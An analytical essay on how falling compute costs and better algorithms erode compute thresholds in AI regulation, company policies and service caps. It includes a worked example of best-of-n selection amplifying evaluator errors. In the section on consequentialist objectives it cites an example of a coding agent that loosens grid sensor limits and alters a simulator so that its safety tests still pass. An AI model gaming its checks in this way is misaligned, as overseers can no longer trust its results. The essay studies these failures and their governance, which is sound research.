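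Anthropic's 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. In 2024 the company replaced this with informal forecasts, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic had no equivalent of the operation counts that cryptographers use to derive their margins.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also no longer includes the fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but it gives no number for "significantly". It has a similar rule for models it uses internally.

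Anthropic probably dropped the fourfold trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. None of this is a specific reason for dropping the trigger, though knowing exactly when to test may seem less valuable if the tests can't establish how high the risk is.

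Another part of the policy still uses effective compute, in the threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research. In 2024, Anthropic defined that threshold as two years of normal growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model occurring within one year. It put normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth would be roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic now illustrates the same idea with a 3-fold rise in compute and a 3-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency, which together give 9-fold growth in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when progress doubles.

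In July Anthropic revised this threshold again, deciding that it would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed progress by as much. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

Regular reports avoid the need to measure effective compute, but they come at the same interval however fast models improve. In Anthropic's example, a company that reports every six months would see effective compute grow 3-fold between reports in a normal year, or 9-fold if the pace of progress doubled. The separate analyses for more capable models should cover some of this growth, provided Anthropic recognizes the jump in capability.

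### A legal threshold that can move in either direction

The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be above this threshold by the end of 2024.

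Lawmakers expected the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold to go out of date. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend it through delegated acts (secondary legislation) and names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold so far, since a table Ansari published in September 2026 still gives it as 10^25 floating-point operations.

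It is unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in June 2024 would have taken about 10^24 two years later. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would have taken about 4 × 10^22. A regulator who wants to cover every model with the abilities of a 2024 frontier model therefore needs to lower the threshold. But Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who have studied how to update it, recommend raising it to 10^26 with periodic reviews. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and a regulator who wants to supervise only the largest has to raise it.

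The aim of identifying the leading developers conflicts with the aim of covering all models above a given capability, because efficiency and compute budgets have both been growing. A compute threshold that rises with the largest budgets keeps identifying the leading developers, but models as capable as those that first caused concern fall further and further below it. For an AI service with a fixed task and a fixed compute budget, only a threshold that falls as efficiency improves is useful.

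California's legislators briefly tried to write effective compute into law. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047, which covered models trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". Because this wording tied the standard to 2024 algorithms, the raw compute needed for a model to be covered would have fallen as algorithms improved. Developers would also have had to predict their model's benchmark results and compare them with those of a model that might not exist. At the end of 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

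The final bill returned to raw compute and covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency was to update the compute threshold from 2027. The cost condition would have weakened the rule as compute prices fell, because training runs just above 10^26 FLOP would have been exempt once they cost less than $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill, saying a key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

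### Nothing for inference

All these legal thresholds apply to training. In *Beyond Training*, the source of the September table, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, a 2023 US executive order with a 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold, and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them imposes an obligation based on inference compute. Only the EU Act had legal force by then, because President Trump had revoked the US order in January 2025 and the UK code is not statutory. His comparison also leaves out newer US state laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

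Even so, the gap matters for AI services. A company could train a model just below the training-compute threshold, then let it make thousands of attempts at each task or run it inside an elaborate agent program. The EU presumption would treat this model the same as one that answers each question once. Drexler's proposal would instead limit the compute a service uses for each task, while allowing its developers far more.

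### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If *T*₀ is the original threshold and *m* the yearly efficiency multiplier, then after *t* years the threshold should be

*T* = *T*₀ / *m*^*t*

This rearranges the earlier formula for effective compute to keep *T* × *m*^*t* constant, so the permitted effective compute never grows. Proposals for international treaties usually ask for regular reviews instead of a formula. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of such proposals, describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil in which the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold.

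Nobody knows *m* well enough to rely on a formula. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that falls 3-fold a year reaches about 4 × 10^22 after five years. At 16-fold a year, it reaches about 10^19, little more than Karpathy used to reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes. The rule lets dangerous models through if the rate is too low and would soon apply to students if it is too high.

Members who meet yearly can use new evidence, but the meeting may come too late if progress is as uneven as it was in the speedrun. They also have to agree on a new number, which powerful companies will have reasons to oppose.

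MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses part of this problem by setting its limits below the level its drafters consider dangerous with current algorithms, which leaves a buffer for later progress. The treaty would also monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, partly so that its technical body could learn about improvements made despite the restrictions. A regulator who sees only the largest runs might not learn about a more efficient method until someone had used it to train a very capable model.

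The drafters chose 10^22 partly because hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident. They estimate such a run would take about a week on 16 H100s, which assumes the chips run at close to their full rated speed. If efficiency kept improving, the treaty's members would eventually have to choose between monitoring hobbyists and leaving some potentially dangerous runs unmonitored.

Lowering a threshold for new training runs does not restrict models people have already downloaded, so the draft forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training on models that predate the treaty. Its drafters accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, but think governments could prevent large modifications.

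That limit may be looser than it looks. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it allows modifications that use up to 1 percent as much compute, which was enough for many of the improvements that Davidson, Denain and colleagues studied. Better post-training methods would loosen the limit further.

### Counting inference and borrowed compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the training thresholds but count some of the compute that developers can now leave out. They recommend counting inference compute above the normal amount, using rough exchange rates between inference and training compute. They also propose adjustments for three ways of building on earlier training.

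One of these is fine-tuning. They suggest that US regulators count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because its effect on general performance becomes statistically significant at about that point. Another is model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute, so a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as between 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The EU threshold falls within that range, so the choice of estimate could decide whether the Act's presumption applies.

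The third adjustment is for reusing an existing model, for example by distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos would assume that reuse cuts training compute by up to about tenfold, so a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25. This would catch only some of the small services distilled from large models. DistilBERT cut training compute about thirtyfold, and a small service may need so little training that even a thirtyfold adjustment would leave it far below the threshold.

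Adjustments of this kind convert raw compute into effective compute one technique at a time. They are easier to apply than a general measure because an auditor can ask whether a developer used distillation and look up the factor. But they cover only techniques that regulators know about and whose effects they have estimated. A better optimizer such as Muon would need its own factor, and a new one when someone improved it.

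Ord has a more basic objection to counting inference. Training thresholds are meant to separate potentially dangerous models from the rest, so that a regulator can classify a model once instead of following every use of it. If inference counts, the classification depends on how people use the model. By his rule of thumb, using 100 times the normal inference compute is equivalent to about 25 times the training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then be below the EU threshold for a customer who uses the normal amount of inference compute, and well above it for one who uses 100 times as much. The developer may not control that choice, especially if it has released the weights.

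Ord suggests a possible compromise with two thresholds. Regulation would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if they were trained to make good use of extra inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Most leading models now have such training, so the lower threshold might soon be the only one that matters.

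His objection is weaker for the kind of service Drexler describes, because the operator specifies the task and the budget in advance. If that budget covers the whole job, a regulator could calculate the maximum inference it allows without tracking what each customer does.

Enforcing a compute limit would still require someone to measure the compute used. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 already rely on technology in commercial use. For instance, cloud companies could keep records of inference, much as they do for large training customers. Inference is harder to track than training because it consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and inspecting them raises privacy problems that inspecting a training run does not. Ansari also found no method that would be adequate against a state determined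 to evade it. Most of his evidence comes from large commercial providers, so it applies less well to models that people run on their own machines.

### Restricting the research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict the research that makes compute limits less effective. In principle, this addresses the cause of the problem. If *m* stayed close to 1, a threshold in raw compute would remain meaningful for a long time.

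Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI development for more than a few months. Barnett works at MIRI, and the system of controls he analyses is based on its draft treaty, so his paper is not an independent endorsement. He wants the restrictions to target research that increases general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train one model across many separate sites, so that people could keep developing safer uses.

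Barnett also explains why such restrictions would be difficult to verify. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly, but some researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, and a government with no such programmes would have trouble proving it. But he points out that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project.

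The speedrun suggests that inspectors could not find this research by looking for large training runs. By early 2025, a record run used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly 20,000 times less than the threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft. Yet the contest produced Muon, which developers of large models now use. A ban could still slow the field, because most of the contest's gains came from published ideas. Limits on large training runs would also make it harder to test methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

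It would also be hard to decide what to forbid. An optimizer that trains a better translator will probably train a better general model too. A large share of recent progress may have come from better training data, which people can produce without doing anything that looks like algorithmic research. As Barnett notes, controls on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. Agents can already spend days at a time improving a training program, which is a step in that direction.

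### When small machines are enough

Barnett argues that compute thresholds work only if training an advanced model requires a large cluster that governments can monitor, and any model that people can train below the threshold is harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Governments can respond for a while by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, but he thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

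He gives no date for this, and nobody knows how much compute such a model would take. As a rough illustration, suppose it would take 10^25 FLOP with present methods. At the speed MIRI's drafters assume, one H100 could perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so efficiency would have to improve about 300-fold before one chip could do this in a year. That would take a little over five years at 3-fold a year and about 17 months at 60-fold, the two ends of the range Barnett cites.

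These times are probably too short. An H100 is a data-centre chip, faster than a consumer card, and it might not have enough memory for the model. Efficiency also seems to grow more slowly at small budgets, and the 60-fold rate applies only to catching up with existing models. However, a determined group could use dozens of chips, so compute control could fail well before a single card is enough.

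Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that loses track of chips might, with difficulty, find them again. He adds that preventing a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than containing it afterwards, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a handful. He worries less about inference if dangerous results require a lot of it, since people might then need large clusters that governments already monitor.

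Better monitoring technology may arrive too slowly to help. Ansari notes that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute. Chips with tamper-resistant meters could be used to check those reports, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If efficiency tripled every year over that period, the compute needed for a fixed result would fall by a factor of 400 to 6,500. Even perfectly accurate meters might then miss the training runs that mattered, because those runs would be small enough for older, unmetered chips.

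### The dispute over fixed thresholds

In a well-known 2024 critique, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker called compute thresholds short-sighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that thresholds don't account for the many techniques that dramatically improve performance without adding to training FLOP. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a threshold encourages companies to get their models under it without necessarily making them less dangerous. If so, the rule would give developers another reason to improve efficiency.

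Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but still think compute is a useful first filter. Developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Large training runs also need a lot of chips and electricity, which makes them easier to detect than a new algorithm or dataset. And a threshold exempts most developers from rules meant for a few. Pistillo and Villalobos describe thresholds as simple but imprecise, and Ansari considers them necessary but not sufficient. On this view, a model that crosses the threshold should go through further tests, but crossing it doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous.

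The defence works best for the most capable models, since their developers have usually also had the largest compute budgets. Hooker's criticism applies more to developers who catch up on much smaller budgets.

Flagging too many models is acceptable in a first filter, because the later tests will clear the harmless ones. Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct, since that model may never reach those tests, and better algorithms make this error more common. The EU Act partly addresses the problem by letting the Commission also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but officials must first find out that the model exists and what it can do.

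## How long a cap lasts, by unit and by remedy

A regulator who sets a compute threshold, or a company that caps a service, normally leaves some room between what the system can do that day and what would be dangerous. The safety margin *S* is the factor by which effective compute could grow before the system reached the dangerous level. If the efficiency multiplier *m* stays constant and the cap does not change, the margin runs out when *m*^*t* = *S*. The cap therefore lasts

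*t* = ln *S* / ln *m* years

For a tenfold margin, the rates from the earlier cases give very different lifetimes.

| Case | Yearly multiplier *m* | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed-integer solvers, in time on fixed hardware | 1.22 | 11.6 years |
| Stockfish, in time on fixed hardware | 1.54 | 5.3 years |
| Training small language models, in FLOP | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| Training language models in general, in FLOP | 3 | 2.1 years |
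| Running language models, in dollars | 13 | 11 months |
| Catching up with existing models, median estimate | 16 | 10 months |
| Catching up with existing models, high estimate | 60 | 7 months |

AES has held up better than any of these, and a tenfold margin set when the US government adopted it would still be intact.

Because the lifetime depends on the logarithm of the margin, a stricter cap lasts only a little longer. Halving the cap doubles the margin, but at *m* = 3 this adds less than eight months. At that rate, a fixed FLOP cap would need a margin of about 59,000 to hold for ten years.

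Nobody knows *S* or *m* well. If the true margin could be anything from 3 to 100, then at *m* = 3 the cap might last anywhere from one year to more than four. Progress also comes in jumps, and speedrun contestants would have used up a tenfold margin before the first annual review.

The multiplier may also depend on who else is capped. Forethought argues that larger training runs make scale-dependent methods easier to discover, because at that scale even a crude first version clearly beats the old method. Capping everyone's training runs might therefore slow discovery, but capping one service does not, since its developers can adopt whatever less restricted companies find.

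### What loosens each unit

Better algorithms loosen a cap set in any unit, while better hardware loosens caps only in some units. AI chip speed has grown by about 35 percent a year, based on the doubling time in Rahman (2024), *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

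Chips have also become more expensive, so a cap on the number of chips can loosen faster than a cap on spending. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with its GB300, from 2025. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, or 37 times the performance per dollar. Upgrading could therefore have raised performance roughly 200-fold under a one-chip cap, but only 37-fold under a fixed hardware budget. At Rahman's rate, speed would have grown only about 15-fold in those nine years. His figure describes a trend in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI compares two flagship products, so the rate at which better hardware loosens a cap on chips is uncertain.

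A cap in seconds is weaker still if the operator can add machines. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. A service whose hardware grew at the same rate would do 2.5 times as many operations per second each year, because it would have both better chips and more of them. The following table combines these hardware trends with an algorithmic multiplier of 3.

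| Unit of the cap | What loosens it | Combined yearly multiplier | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FLOP | Algorithms | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Chips, with fixed running time | Algorithms and faster chips | 4.1 | 1.6 years |
| Money | Algorithms, cheaper hardware and price cuts | 4.5, before price cuts | 1.5 years |
| Seconds | Algorithms, faster chips and more chips in parallel | 7.5 | 1.1 years |

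The figure for a cap in seconds has no natural ceiling, because an operator can buy chips faster than the market grows. The figure for a cap in money can jump when a buyer changes supplier. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin, and Epoch AI finds that the average buyer gets less performance per dollar than the best chips on sale offer. The multiplier for a cap in tokens depends on how much better a model uses each token and how large the model is, so no single hardware trend captures it.

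Of these units, FLOP makes a cap last longest, but choosing it doesn't help much if algorithms improve very quickly. At a 60-fold multiplier, a cap with a tenfold margin lasts less than seven months if it is set in FLOP and between five and six months if it is set in seconds.

### One design service over five years

Suppose a service designs metal brackets under a cap of one trillion FLOP per request. It generates 100 candidates at 10 billion FLOP each, scores them with an evaluator trained on engineers' preferences, and delivers the highest-scoring one. If the computation per candidate falls to a third of its previous level each year, the same cap allows 24,300 candidates after five years.

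Researchers usually measure the optimization pressure from this kind of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far selection shifts the service's output away from what it would produce at random. To calculate it, give each candidate a rank *u* between 0 and 1, the share of all possible candidates that it outscores. Without selection, every rank is equally likely. The best of *n* candidates has a rank below *u* only if all *n* of them do, which has probability *u*^*n*. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of rank *u* by *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the selected candidates:

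KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 100 candidates this is 3.6, and for 24,300 it is 9.1. Each tripling of *n* adds about 1.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winning design scores 2.5 standard deviations above average in the first year and about 4.1 after five years of improvement. By these figures, a 243-fold increase in candidates might seem a modest change.

KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*, so it understates how much more common rare candidates can become. The factor *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) is never greater than *n*, so choosing the best of *n* can make any kind of design at most *n* times as common as it was before selection. Suppose one candidate bracket in 10,000 has a dangerously thin section between the points where the evaluator checks for stress. Such a bracket is light and cheap and appears strong, so it gets the top score whenever it turns up. The service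 delivers one in about 1 percent of requests when it chooses from 100 candidates, and in about 91 percent when it chooses from 24,300. That increase in candidates raises the KL divergence 2.5-fold and the rate of dangerous brackets about 90-fold.

### When a higher score means a worse design

Harder selection can also lower the average quality of what a service delivers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with language models at OpenAI. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as imperfect evaluators, then picked the answers that these evaluators scored highest.

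True quality rose at first and then fell as *n* increased. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality over an unselected answer fitted

*R* = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *α* describes how quickly quality rises at first, and *β* describes how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The bracket service stays within the range they tested.

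The next table applies the formula to the service. It shows the gain as a percentage of the largest gain that selection can achieve, and the two right-hand columns are based on different assumptions about where quality peaks.

| Year | Candidates | KL | Gain if the peak is at 100 | Gain if the peak is at 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 3.6 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 300 | 4.7 | 98% | 99% |
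| 2 | 900 | 5.8 | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 6.9 | 85% | 99% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 8.0 | 76% | 97% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 9.1 | 66% | 94% |

An operator who chose 100 candidates because that number gave the best brackets would lose about a third of the benefit of selection in five years, without changing the cap. If bracket quality instead peaks at 1,000 candidates, the brackets improve for two years and then decline to roughly where they started. In both cases the evaluator's score rises every year, so an operator who watches only the score would miss the decline.

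Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the evaluator was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. More training data and larger evaluators reduced the problem. A larger answer-writing model did not make it noticeably worse, although they compared only two sizes. They reported averages and used another model to measure "true" quality, so their results don't show how often selection would produce something people would consider dangerous.

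Later theory gives some idea of how fast an evaluator has to improve to keep up. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that the loss from an evaluator's errors can grow with the square root of (*n* × *ε*²), where *n* is the number of candidate answers and *ε*² is the evaluator's average squared error on answers sampled without selection. For the bracket service, that worst-case loss would grow about 16-fold in five years if the evaluator didn't improve. To hold it steady, the developer would have to cut the squared error to a third each year, because the number of candidates triples. Huang, Block and colleagues also point out that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual request.

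Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reached a similar requirement by asking how many human comparisons an evaluator needs. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln *M*, KL)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once KL exceeds ln *M*, more search has nothing reliable to work with. Since KL grows with ln *n*, the comparisons have to increase in proportion to the candidates. If 10,000 comparisons were just enough for the bracket service in its first year, it would need about 2.4 million after five. Better algorithms multiply the candidates at no extra cost, but somebody has to pay engineers to compare brackets.

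Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question, again using a large model in place of human judges. Their formula fitted well, though for the smallest evaluator a logarithm without the square root did about as well. The exact law is uncertain, but under either version, returns to data diminish strongly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general argument. It gives conditions under which an AI system pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because producing a very bad outcome takes skill. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective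 shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

In their model, a designer could prevent this by putting enough information about human preferences into the objective, but the amount needed may be impractically large. The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about other outcomes, or nothing beyond a cluster of similar ones. People and trained evaluators generalize better than that, so the requirement may be much too pessimistic for a bracket.

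Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimizing an imperfect objective can give better results than not optimizing at all, if the optimization is suitably limited. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It supports the idea behind a resource cap, but it shows only that a good limit exists, not how to find it for a real service. If a company found that limit and expressed it in FLOP, better algorithms would still move the service away from it.

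### Ways to hold the search steady

Freezing the whole service prevents the most change. With a cap in FLOP and no memory between requests, the bracket service still examines 100 candidates per request after five years. With a cap in seconds, replacing the chips at Rahman's rate of improvement would raise this to about 450. Sending the same request 243 times amounts to choosing from 24,300 candidates, so the operator also has to limit repeated requests. Freezing blocks all improvements too, so the operator cannot add information about a new alloy or repair the blind spot for thin sections without releasing a new version.

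Capping the number of candidates is less drastic. The service could keep its limit of 100 and use the algorithmic savings to lower its running costs, with each request taking about 4 billion FLOP by the fifth year. An operator might choose the limit with a method such as HedgeTune, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes for finding the setting that avoids overoptimization. If the generator and evaluator didn't change, the limit would also keep any rare kind of bracket at no more than 100 times its original frequency.

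A candidate cap is weak because developers can move the selection into training. Suppose each new generator learns to imitate perfectly the brackets that the previous version selected. A typical candidate from the second version then scores as well with the evaluator as the best of 100 from the first. The best of 100 candidates from the second version is equivalent to the best of 10,000 originals, and after one more upgrade, to the best of a million. With the cap still at 100 candidates, the search has intensified far more in two upgrades than it would in five years under an unchanged FLOP cap. Real imitation is imperfect, but chess programs and language models already improve through cycles of this kind.

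An auditor could catch this by measuring the KL divergence from the original generator, which would rise from 3.6 to 8.2 and then 12.8. This check works only while the developer keeps using one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL divergence far more than best-of-*n* selection does for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. A small, targeted change to a model can also greatly alter its behaviour while KL stays low.

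Shrinking the FLOP cap on a schedule also covers changes to the generator, provided the schedule matches efficiency growth, and any mismatch compounds each year. If the operator cuts the cap threefold each year while efficiency grows tenfold, the service will examine the equivalent of about 41,000 original candidates after five years. If efficiency only doubles each year, it will examine about 13, and customers will get worse brackets than they did at the start.

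Capping effective compute doesn't require a forecast. Before each release, the operator gives the original version more and more compute until it matches the new one, as Hippke did with old and new Stockfish, and then divides the cap by the ratio of the original version's compute to the new version's. The cap then follows actual progress, including sudden jumps. This method fails when the original version can't match the new one at any budget, as happened with many of the solver problems. Even when the two versions match in average quality, they may make different mistakes and so produce dangerous brackets at different rates.

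An effective-compute cap also has an inherent drawback, because it holds performance constant on whatever task the operator measures. Customers get brackets of the same quality at a lower price, but they don't get better brackets. An operator who wants better brackets has to raise the cap and needs other evidence that the additional search is safe.

Capability and safety tests at each upgrade can provide such evidence, and they reduce usefulness the least, because any version that passes can go into service. They don't limit search intensity. Testers look directly for the failures the cap was meant to prevent, and the main difficulty is detecting rare ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one delivered bracket in 10,000 is dangerous, they need to test about 30,000 brackets without a failure. At ten minutes of an engineer's time per bracket, that takes 5,000 hours per release.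 The company could automate the checks, but not with the evaluator that selected the brackets, because the dangerous ones are exactly those it wrongly approved.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to change how the service uses its extra candidates. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, first uses the scores of many candidates to set a cutoff. It then draws candidates at random and is more likely to accept one the further its score is above the cutoff. A separate setting controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores, so adding candidates makes it follow this rule more accurately without favouring high scores more. They prove that average quality stays above a fixed floor however large *n* becomes. In their tests on school mathematics problems, the results of best-of-*n* selection eventually got worse as *n* grew, while those of their method levelled off.

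This property is attractive for a service whose cap keeps loosening, and it lowers quality only slightly. But a developer needs to know how large the evaluator's errors are to choose the best setting, and can always make the rule greedier later. The guarantee also covers average quality, not the worst bracket, and an upgraded generator would need a new analysis.

Each method misses something different, so an operator could sensibly combine several, for example by freezing the service between releases, limiting candidates and repeated requests, and testing each new version with an independent evaluator. None of these requires an accurate forecast of *m*.

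### Which of Drexler's limits depend on the budget

Drexler expects a penalty on computation to keep off-task planning out of a service. The duration formula applies to this penalty too. Suppose an off-task ability would slightly improve a service's results, but the penalty for the computation it needs is 100 times the benefit. If the computation needed falls threefold a year and the penalty's weight stays fixed, the ability becomes worth including after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. To keep it out, the developer has to triple the weight every year, but the same penalty also limits useful search within the task.

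If compute is given any weight above zero, an ability that contributes nothing is not worth including, which supports Drexler's argument. However, developers must also notice and remove such abilities, and they have little reason to do so once the abilities use negligible compute. General-purpose language models have already weakened this part of the argument, because developers find it economical to train one model for many tasks at once, such as translating text, writing code and planning journeys.

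Abundant computation also affects Drexler's proposal to keep certain abilities in separate tools. He suggests that a system with access to an efficient outside tool will not develop the same ability internally if the pressure to save resources is strong enough. Anyone who monitors calls to the tool can then see when the system uses that ability. This, too, depends on the internal version using a lot of computation.

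Drexler's limits on information and access don't weaken in the same way. A bracket service without the password to the factory's machines won't obtain it merely by examining 24,300 brackets instead of 100. Drexler also proposes monitoring which other services a system uses. Software that organizes food production would normally use services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons should raise an alarm. That rule is equally clear whether the system considers ten plans or ten million, although a system that searches harder may find unexpected uses for the services it is allowed to call.

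A bounded task likewise stays bounded when computation gets cheaper. If the objective covers one bracket and ends on delivery, the service gains nothing from remote or long-term effects, however many designs it considers. But bounding the task doesn't rule out the thin bracket or the grid agent's trick with the sensor limits, because both fall within the task.

To catch perverse plans like these, Drexler relies largely on models that predict human approval. These are learned evaluators, much like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, and a planner that searches harder will find more plans that score well but that people would not approve. An approval model good enough to screen the best of 100 plans may therefore be inadequate for the best of 24,300. If Huang and colleagues' worst case applies, the model's squared error has to fall as fast as the planner's search grows, even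 though the task, the access rules and the FLOP cap have stayed the same.
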